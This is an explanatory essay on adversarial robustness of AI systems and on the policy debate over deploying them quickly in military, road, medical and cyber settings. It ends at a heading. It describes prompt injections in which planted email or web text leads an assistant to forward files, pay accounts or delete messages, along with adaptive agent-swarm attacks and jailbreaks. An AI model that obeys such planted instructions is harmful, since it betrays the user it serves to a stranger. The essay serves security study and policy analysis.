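# Adversarial robustness of AI systems in open environments and what it means for deployment

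## What adversarial robustness is and what open environments add

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to behave as intended on inputs chosen by someone who wants it to fail. Suppose an assistant built on a large language model reads a user's email and can send messages, delete them and make payments. A stranger sends the user an email that looks mostly like a query about an invoice but includes instructions for the assistant to forward certain files and pay a certain account. A robust assistant treats these instructions as part of the email's content and carries on with the user's work, while one that lacks robustness may follow them.

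This assistant is an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as email, code or a browser as well as producing text. It works in an open environment, where nobody can list all the inputs in advance and strangers can write some of them. A program that browses the web also works in an open environment, as does a car's camera, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Failures matter most in critical domains, where a wrong action can kill people, disable essential services or do irreversible damage. Defence, medicine, transport and infrastructure all include such work. People who agree that current systems are imperfectly robust still disagree about how fast to deploy them in these domains, and part of that disagreement is about what robustness is and how to measure it.

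The problem predates language models and began with email. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past filters by adding "good words" to their messages. About ten years later Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that very small changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it.

### Reliability and robustness

Reliability is how rarely a system fails on ordinary inputs that nobody chose to break it. Researchers express it as an average loss, where the loss L is a number that rises with how wrong an output is:

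$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, y the correct response and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. D is the distribution from which ordinary inputs come, and the symbol E stands for the average over it. To describe robustness, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside the average:

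$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attacker can make, and the maximum selects the change δ that does the most damage. The average is still over ordinary inputs, but the attacker may alter each one before the model receives it. Adversarial training follows directly from this formula. The developer searches for a damaging change to each training example, trains the model on the altered version so that it learns to resist such attacks, and repeats.

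The two averages can be far apart. If the assistant mishandles 10 of 1,000 ordinary emails, and each mishandled email counts as 1 and every other email as 0, its average loss is 0.01 and it scores 99%. Now suppose a stranger can add one of ten million possible paragraphs to each email, and for 995 of the emails at least one of those paragraphs makes the assistant obey the stranger. The worst-case loss is then 0.995, and the same assistant scores 0.5%. It would get that score even if only ten of the paragraphs worked on each of those 995 emails. A tester who drew paragraphs at random would then find a working one about once in a million draws and would probably declare the assistant safe, although an attacker could search for working paragraphs and would need only one.

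Real systems have gaps nearly this wide. Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits, and it read 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they shifted each pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%, though this one-step attack is far from the strongest available. After adversarial training, a network of the same design read 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Adversarial training can therefore reduce the weakness, at least on a task as simple as reading digits.

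Ordinary testing can miss failures of this sort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A fault that rare hardly matters for reliability, since it will seldom hurt anyone by accident, but it matters a good deal once somebody is deliberately looking for it.

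Robustness is also harder to measure than reliability. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. That share can't be computed exactly for models of any useful size, so testers run attacks and count the examples the model still classifies correctly. The result is only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often far below the real figure. A reliability estimate becomes more stable as the sample grows, whereas better attacks can only lower a robustness estimate. A high estimate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak.

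### What a threat model states

A threat model defines the set S by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can try. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters.

An attacker targeting the email assistant might want to direct a payment to a particular account, obtain a copy of a confidential file, or delete a message. These goals differ in difficulty, and a defence may stop one but miss another. The attacker is a stranger who can send emails with attachments but cannot edit the user's request or the developer's standing instructions. This threat model does not cover an attacker who has stolen the user's password, and other security measures have to handle that case.

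The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between them. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The rule is reasonable for the email assistant too, because if the assistant is a commercial product, the stranger can buy a subscription and practise on a private copy before writing to anyone.

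Studies of systems that label one picture at a time can easily leave out the last part of a threat model, which is what the attacker can try. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, covers this under a separate heading. It considers whether the attacker acts once or over many steps, whether the attacker changes strategy, and whether the effect outlasts an update to the system. The survey also makes two points that apply far beyond such systems. Testing one fixed alteration against one fixed defence provides no evidence about an attacker who knows the defence or can try again, and resistance to random damage is no evidence of resistance to deliberate damage.

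A robustness figure therefore has no clear meaning without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, makes this point about the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack works. Tampering with training data and putting a printed patch in front of a camera are different risks, so comparing one system's rate for the first with another system's rate for the second doesn't show which system is more robust. Even for the same system and attacker, a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario can differ greatly, because a scenario may allow hundreds of attempts.

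### Altered images, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most of the mathematics above was developed to study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In the standard image version, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount that is too small to change the correct label. This threat model is artificial, because few real attackers need to keep their changes invisible, but its precision lets researchers compare results across years. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of images correctly under attack in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model on the RobustBench ranking, with the same limit on pixel changes and a more demanding set of attacks. Despite this progress, that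 model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, even with only ten categories and a tightly restricted attacker.

Language models made it possible to attack an AI system with ordinary words. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI reads, so that the AI serves the attacker instead of its user. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes one in which text hidden in an online document leads an email assistant to delete the user's messages. A jailbreak is an input with which the user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving help with a weapon. The methods overlap, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the developer or the public is harmed, while in a prompt injection the user is the victim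 and often never sees the planted text. NIST divides these attacks slightly differently, calling them direct prompt injection when the user supplies the text and indirect prompt injection when it comes from an outside source, such as a web page or the stranger's email.

The distinction matters for deployment because a company can require its users to have accounts, limit their use and ban them, but it has no such control over everyone who might send those users an email.

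### One stream for instructions and data

An assistant can obey a stranger because its language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, then another. Developers add markers to show which part came from whom, and they train the model to give more weight to some parts than to others. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing outside the model enforces them, so whether they have any effect depends on what the model learned in training.

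Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed a piece of a command could take over the database. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals not to expect the same fix for language models. Databases handle commands and data separately, but in a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no boundary between commands and data for a fix to restore.

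Evidence from inside the models supports him. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained small classifiers to detect what each marker changed in a model's internal activity. It then applied the classifiers to conversations in which the markers were missing or wrong. The internal activity followed the style of the text far more than its marker. When a passage was written the way users write, the classifiers identified it as the user's, even if the marker labelled it as outside material. The models tested had internals open to inspection, so the result may not fully apply to every commercial system, though it fits the behaviour that attackers exploit.

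Better labelling therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls separators, role labels and written warnings useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that a hard boundary would need a record of where each piece of text came from, kept outside the token stream so that no wording can forge it. Information-flow control uses such records to label data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one representation.

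All of these arguments concern guarantees. A model with no enforced boundary may still ignore nearly every planted instruction, and the arguments don't establish how small the remaining share can become.

### What a robust system has to do

To count as robust, a system must behave correctly under a stated threat model, even against attackers who adapt, without refusing ordinary work.

The condition about adapting exists because tests without it have often made weak defences look strong. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack according to how the particular defence responds. Carlini and colleagues describe how static tests misled image researchers. Many standard attacks search for a damaging change by following the slope of the loss, and some defences only flattened or scrambled that slope. The attacks then failed and the defence appeared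 to work, but an attacker could still find damaging changes by searching another way. The same group calls robustness a negative goal, because the attacker needs only one successful attack and the defender has to show that there are none. In practice, the closest a defender can come to showing this is to have people try hard to break the system for a long time and fail. This is usually done through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

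Robustness would be trivial without the condition about ordinary work, because an assistant that ignored all email would resist every malicious message while being useless. Training the assistant to disregard anything in an email that looks like an instruction is a subtler and more tempting form of the same failure, since honest emails are full of instructions. A colleague asks to move a meeting to Tuesday, a supplier asks for payment by the end of the month, and the user may want the assistant to deal with both. Often the supplier's request differs from a fraudster's only in facts that lie outside the message.

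Bunzel measured how much ordinary accuracy image classifiers lose when they are made robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so its error rate on those images is about thirteen times higher. Across four test settings covering 186 adversarially trained models, average accuracy on unaltered images was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of that gap reflects differences in design, because the robust models often use older architectures. Comparing each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design narrows the range to between 3.5 and 17.5 points. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the setting. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that where attacks are very unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm, even a small drop in everyday accuracy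 may be too much. That description fits a photo-sorting program but not an assistant that can make payments.

### Why open environments make this hard

In the image benchmarks, the set S is defined exactly as all pictures within a certain distance of the original. A developer can search this set, train against it, and, for small models, prove properties of the model's behavior on it. No one can give such a definition for the emails a stranger might write. These can be of any length, in any language or tone, with or without attachments, and no measure of distance separates the harmless from the harmful. David C warns against filters that block known malicious phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Training on examples of attacks has a similar problem, because the examples can never be complete and the developer has to hope that the model generalizes from them.

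Access is also easy to get. To attack a model that reads only a factory's own sensors, someone must first break into the factory. An attacker can reach the email assistant just by sending it a message, because its job is to receive messages from strangers. NIST lists the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will later read as a distinct capability, which it calls resource control. Anyone with an email account or a website has some of it. The attack doesn't require the user to click on anything or make a mistake.

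Attackers can also respond to a repair, which ordinary faults do not do. Road signs do not fade in a new way because an engineer has fixed a system that misread them, but a fraudster whose message fails can write another. Kurakin and colleagues report that static prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by the middle of 2025, and that within months several groups had succeeded again by revising their attacks. Later models have done much better against human competitors, and the contest between attackers and defenders continues. A good result therefore depends on the attackers at the time as well as on the model.

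Finally, the system itself changes. The company gives the assistant access to a calendar one month and a bank account the next, and the user finds new jobs for it. Each added tool increases what an attacker can gain by fooling the same model with the same message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports a warning from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, that an injection which once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions. Security engineers limit the damage by least privilege, giving a system only the access its present task needs, but users want an assistant largely because it can do many things. New tools also combine in ways that are hard to foresee. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine for an administrator but together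 make a ransomware attack. A test of the assistant is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after its tools and model version change.

### How small chances add up

Open environments also allow attackers to try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that a single attempt fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. If the assistant resists 99.5% of malicious emails, p is 0.5%. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is then 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

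| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.5% | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 39% |

To keep the risk over 200 attempts at 1%, the developer has to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could plausibly make ten thousand attempts, especially if they don't care which of ten thousand users falls victim.

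Real attempts are not independent, so the danger can be lower or higher than independence would imply. A failed message sent 200 times may fail every time for the same reason, and a company that notices the first fifty attempts can block the sender. The chance of success also varies from message to message. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found success rates from 2% to 70%, depending on how strongly the model's internal activity represented the planted text as coming from a trusted source. An average p can therefore hide a few messages that nearly always work among many that rarely do.

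Attackers are more dangerous when they can learn from earlier attempts. Kurakin and colleagues set 16 AI agents to search together for injections that would make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's task. The agents shared notes, saw one another's best results and started with a store of strategies that had worked before. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, tested without the protective filters that normally surround it, resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries per scenario, and in 66% when they had their full budget of 320. If every query had the same chance of success, the result at 150 queries would imply about 74% resistance after 320, so the later queries appear to have been more effective. For the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 10%, which matches the measured result. With only 100 scenarios, a difference of a few points could be luck. But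 scenarios vary in difficulty and attacks succeed early on the easy ones, which should leave resistance above the prediction.

A message that fools one copy of an assistant will probably also fool many others, since thousands of users may have the same assistant running on the same model. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many copies of a system fail together. An attacker may need 200 attempts to find a message that fools the first copy, but far fewer to fool the next.

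## The case for deploying quickly

Advocates of fast deployment generally accept that attackers can fool current AI systems. They answer that holding back a useful system does harm as well, and that people overlook this harm because nobody can name the victims. Their argument has five premises:

1. Delay costs lives or weakens security.
2. Rivals and attackers will not wait.
3. Newer models are more robust than older ones, and use in the field teaches what tests cannot.
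4. The people and older systems that AI would replace are fallible too.
5. Developers can patch flaws that appear after deployment.

Supporters of driverless cars talk mostly about the crashes that human drivers cause, while defence officials talk about rivals. Each argument also depends on an assumption about robustness, and these assumptions differ considerably.

### Military AI and the two memoranda of 2026

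The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made the argument bluntly in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race and told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum contains some version of every premise except the one about human fallibility. Its projects include AI models for all three million civilian and military staff, as well as agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

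Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or operators intend, so the phrase covers much more than susceptibility to attack. A model that misleads its operators, or completes a task in a way its commander would have forbidden, is imperfectly aligned even if no enemy has attacked it. Such errors happen at some average rate, which a commander can estimate and perhaps accept, whereas an enemy who can cause an error will pick the moment when it does the most damage. Moving slowly could therefore be more dangerous than a model's own errors but less dangerous than its susceptibility to attack. Hegseth did not estimate any of these risks.

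He also wrote that the leading commercial models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day", and that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days is little time for red-teaming, especially as the department has to test each model with the department's own tools and data attached. Public release also lets a foreign intelligence service start practising attacks on the same model. The department could gain time by testing models before release, as some government testers already do.

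The memorandum is less clear about testing. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, "test and evaluation and certification", and the security approvals that a system needs before it can run on a military network. His list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle, though he could have meant removing whatever holds testing up, such as a shortage of test sites. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that the board will shorten testing and authorization but that the department will keep requiring strict cybersecurity.

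The memorandum's metrics cover deployment speed, use, effect on missions and the objectivity of a model's answers, but not resistance to attack. A project leader who spends an extra month on red-teaming would therefore score worse on speed and no better on the other measures.

Five months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He also required "rigorous" security measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for this work. Agencies had the same 120 days to revise their buying procedures to bring in new models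 rapidly, and the order does not require them to wait for the test methods before adopting models.

The order defines robustness as the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including conditions outside those intended. This definition doesn't mention attackers, so a drone could satisfy it by flying through sandstorms and coping with a broken sensor, yet still misidentify a vehicle that an enemy had painted to deceive it. Elsewhere, the order does cover attackers, providing for joint red-team exercises with AI companies. The officials' test methods will determine how much adversarial robustness an agency has to demonstrate.

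Commentators have read the order in opposite ways. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats its demand for testing as a departure from the Trump administration's earlier guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Both can be right, since *Speed Over Caution* compares the order with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. The order does not mention the 30-day target, though it tells agencies to align their policies with its own.

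### What delay costs on the roads and in hospitals

The civilian argument draws heavily on *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They modelled road deaths under a permissive rule, which allowed the public to use driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and under strict rules, which waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the permissive rule saved more lives under nearly all the conditions they tried. In the long term, it saved more under all of them, in many cases by more than half a million.

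A simple calculation shows why. If a country has D road deaths a year with human drivers, and driverless cars take over a share s of the driving and are safer by a fraction r, then

$$\text{lives saved per year} = D \times s \times r$$

Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars do a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 200 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 1,800. If the country waits ten years for the safer cars, it loses the 2,000 lives that the first cars would have saved. The wait has no benefit if the safer cars would have arrived on the same date either way. Early use might bring them sooner, because engineers can learn from the data that cars collect on the road.

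Early deployment could still backfire by delaying the better cars. In this example each year of delay costs 1,600 lives, so a delay of more than 15 months would wipe out the gain. Such setbacks happen. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

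The RAND model uses average death rates per mile, so it describes reliability. Its conclusion holds under deliberate attack only if the attacks kill fewer people than the cars save (fewer than 200 a year in the example) and no single attack is shocking enough to set the technology back by years. The margin is smallest for cars that are only 10% safer, which are the cars the permissive rule allows.

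Real driverless cars have since done much better than 10%. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo studied the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These miles are too few to compare death rates. American drivers have about 1.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, so even at the human rate the expected number of deaths would be less than one. The difference in serious injuries is still large enough to suggest that delaying deployment would lead to more of them. But few people, if any, were trying to make these cars crash, and the cars will remain this safe in a more hostile setting only if attacks stay rare or the cars resist them.

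In medicine, some of the clearest figures on the harm from delay come from screening. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas, and one radiologist read most examinations while two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. At these rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would miss about 140 cancers that screening with AI would have found for each year it delayed adoption. The number of lives lost would be much smaller, because some of those women would have been diagnosed in time anyway and some of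 the tumours would never have harmed them.

Robustness is a less pressing condition for deploying AI in mammography than on the road. Mammograms come from the hospital's own machines, so an attacker would first have to break into its network, and a radiologist still looks at every examination. The case for deploying quickly is strong when inputs are this controlled, but it doesn't apply to a medical assistant that reads patients' messages, referral letters and web pages, because strangers can write those.

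### Rivals and attackers who will not wait

In defence, the rival that makes delay risky is also the one most likely to attack the system. A targeting system that works in exercises but fails once an enemy tampers with its inputs gives no advantage in a war, and could be worse than having none, because commanders will have come to rely on it. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" holds only if the system that arrives first also works against an opponent who has studied it.

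The best evidence that attackers are gaining from AI comes from cyber defence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December by the UK government's AI testing body, describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. The range is a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but the institute planted none in Zero Energy. The institute built the range with a security firm and spent five months on it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on all 12 of its runs.

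| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But criminals may soon have a similar tool without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by six to ten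 months, and its results up to February 2026 showed a smaller gap. If that gap persists, attackers could have something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, though the institute cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

Real-world attacks have also started to rise. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

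Official advice is that defenders need AI too. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, and that the scale of the problem strains teams who work by hand. It suggests using AI to review source code, sort alerts, work out how small weaknesses could combine into an attack, and respond to several incidents at once, but says people should approve any action with a large impact.

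The same guidance lists prompt injection among the risks and warns that AI systems that have too much access or rely on untrusted inputs can give attackers a new way in. Many defensive agents can't avoid untrusted inputs, because their job is to read logs, emails and files that intruders may have written. Such an agent helps only if it is hard to manipulate or if attackers gain very little by fooling it. The case for deploying quickly is therefore stronger for AI that reviews a company's own code before release than for AI that can shut down the company's servers.

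Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's agent could take a hospital's booking system offline by mistake, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake has usually lost only one attempt.

Outside cyber defence, attackers who use AI are as much a reason for caution as for speed. Giving an AI assistant access to prescriptions doesn't protect a hospital from these attackers. Attackers can also use AI to find better prompt injections, as Kurakin and colleagues did with their team of 16 agents, so every agent deployed in an open environment has to withstand stronger attacks.

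### Newer models and lessons from the field

Some evidence supports Hegseth's statement that models are growing more robust. OpenAI reports, based on offline tests and jailbreak attempts by its own staff and outsiders, that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. But prompt injection is a greater threat to an army, and progress on jailbreaks doesn't guarantee progress against it. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection far more often than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, though attackers using their full budget still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

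A rule that every new model should reach users within 30 days would be justified only if each release were at least as robust as the one it replaces against the attacks that matter to its users, with those users' tools connected. An upward trend in robustness doesn't guarantee this. A new model that is better on average could still have a weakness its predecessor lacked, and 30 days may be too few to find it.

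The argument that systems improve through use is stronger for reliability than for robustness against attack. Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field, report back "within days not years" and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. This makes sense for ordinary faults, because more use exposes more of them for engineers to fix. But attacks don't appear in proportion to use. A state that has found a way to blind a targeting system has good reason to save it for a war, and a spy who can make an assistant leak documents will try to make the leak look like normal traffic. A year without a known attack may therefore mean that the system is robust, that an enemy is holding an attack back, or that an attack has gone unnoticed.

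The department could fill some of this gap by having red teams attack its systems during field trials, without warning the operators. It would also need to record what each system read before it acted, or investigators could not tell a successful injection from an ordinary mistake.

### The people whom AI would replace

Advocates of fast deployment object, with some justification, that critics compare AI with perfection rather than with people, who also make mistakes. Drivers fall asleep, radiologists miss tumours and office workers pay fraudulent invoices. If an accounts clerk falls for one fraudulent email in a hundred, an assistant that falls for one in two hundred is fooled half as often.

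But that comparison is per message, and attackers can prepare differently for the clerk and the assistant. A fraudster can buy the same assistant and rehearse on it repeatedly, but cannot rehearse on a copy of the clerk. The clerk may telephone the supplier if something seems odd, and will probably be warier after being fooled once. The fraudster also has to start almost afresh with the next clerk, while an attack that works on one copy of an assistant can work on the others. A fair test would give the same attackers the same time and money to defeat the clerk and the assistant, and compare how much they stole in each case. Human fallibility supports fast deployment where AI does at least as well on that test. Waymo's record doesn't settle the matter for cars, because it compares human and automated drivers when hardly anyone is attacking either.

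The comparison also depends on whether AI replaces people or assists them. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result is little evidence of what would happen without one.

### Flaws that developers can patch

Software companies routinely release products with unknown flaws and repair them later, and AI has made the repairs faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech that Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, prepared in November. In the speech, Horne noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He said AI was helping people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever".

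Most of these were flaws in ordinary code, where a programmer can find the faulty lines, change them and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no such lines to change, so its developer can only train it to resist a particular attack, and a reworded version may still succeed. OpenAI sensibly checks that GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, but this is a static test of known attacks. For this premise to hold as well for models as for code, patching would have to work on whole families of attack.

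AI has one advantage here. When a company runs its model centrally, one repair protects every user at once, whereas a warning about a new fraud has to reach each clerk separately. Hegseth's 30-day target would also help, because a department that can install a new model quickly can install a repaired one quickly. Without that ability, a military network might keep running a model for months after its weakness had become public. But the department would have to test the repaired model again, because the repair changes it.

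Patching also works only if someone notices the attack and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. It therefore offers good protection for an assistant that prepares payments a bank can hold for a day. It offers much less for a system that aims weapons or controls a power grid, where the first successful attack may kill people before the developers know about the flaw.

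## The case for waiting until robustness is shown

Advocates of waiting argue that anyone who wants to use an AI system in a critical domain should have to show that it withstands attack before deploying it. Even the first successful attack could kill people, and repairing the system afterward would not help them.

Those who favor waiting point to the gap between average and worst-case performance. A targeting system that identifies 99.9% of vehicles correctly in exercises may still be useless in a war, because an enemy who learns what the other 0.1% have in common can give all its vehicles the same features.

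In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung point to the Vietnam War, when American commanders expected electronic surveillance and targeting to transform the battlefield. The Viet Cong devised relatively simple countermeasures, and the technology did not change the war's course. Both researchers work at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. They fear a repeat because the Department of War's January memorandum measures success by speed of adoption. The Vietnam example shows an opponent adapting to a system that was expected to be decisive, though one case from the 1960s can't settle how modern AI will fare.

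There are practical reasons for making the deployer prove robustness. A company that sells a hospital an assistant has the model, the test results and the money to hire a red team, while the patients have none of these and bear much of the harm. Also, a hospital that waits this year can adopt the assistant next year, but it can't take back a lethal dose. Deaths for lack of a useful system can't be undone either, which weakens this second reason. It is strongest where delay does little harm, or where an attack could do far more damage than the system does good.

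### How regulators treat aircraft and medical devices

Makers of other dangerous products already carry this burden. To sell a new airliner in the United States, a company must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA's target for any failure that could destroy the aircraft is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test a design for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two flight computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

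That calculation no longer works if someone can cause both failures on purpose. Two copies of an AI model that read the same malicious message will probably both obey it, so a backup copy adds almost nothing. Aviation regulators treat deliberate interference as a separate problem, and manufacturers deal with it largely by keeping outsiders away from the flight controls, for instance by separating the controls from the passengers' wifi. An assistant whose job is to read strangers' emails can't be protected this way. Aviation is a precedent for requiring the maker to supply the evidence, but its methods of producing that evidence don't carry over to AI.

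Medical devices are a closer match, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets stricter requirements for riskier devices. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, need no approval before sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For the riskiest, such as pacemakers, the maker must submit scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. That standard is lower than proof, and many pacemakers have met it. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale.

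Requiring proof of safety before approval protects the public only if someone independent checks the proof. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after Boeing employees had done much of the safety assessment on the agency's behalf. A flight-control program on the aircraft relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### What six cyber agencies advise

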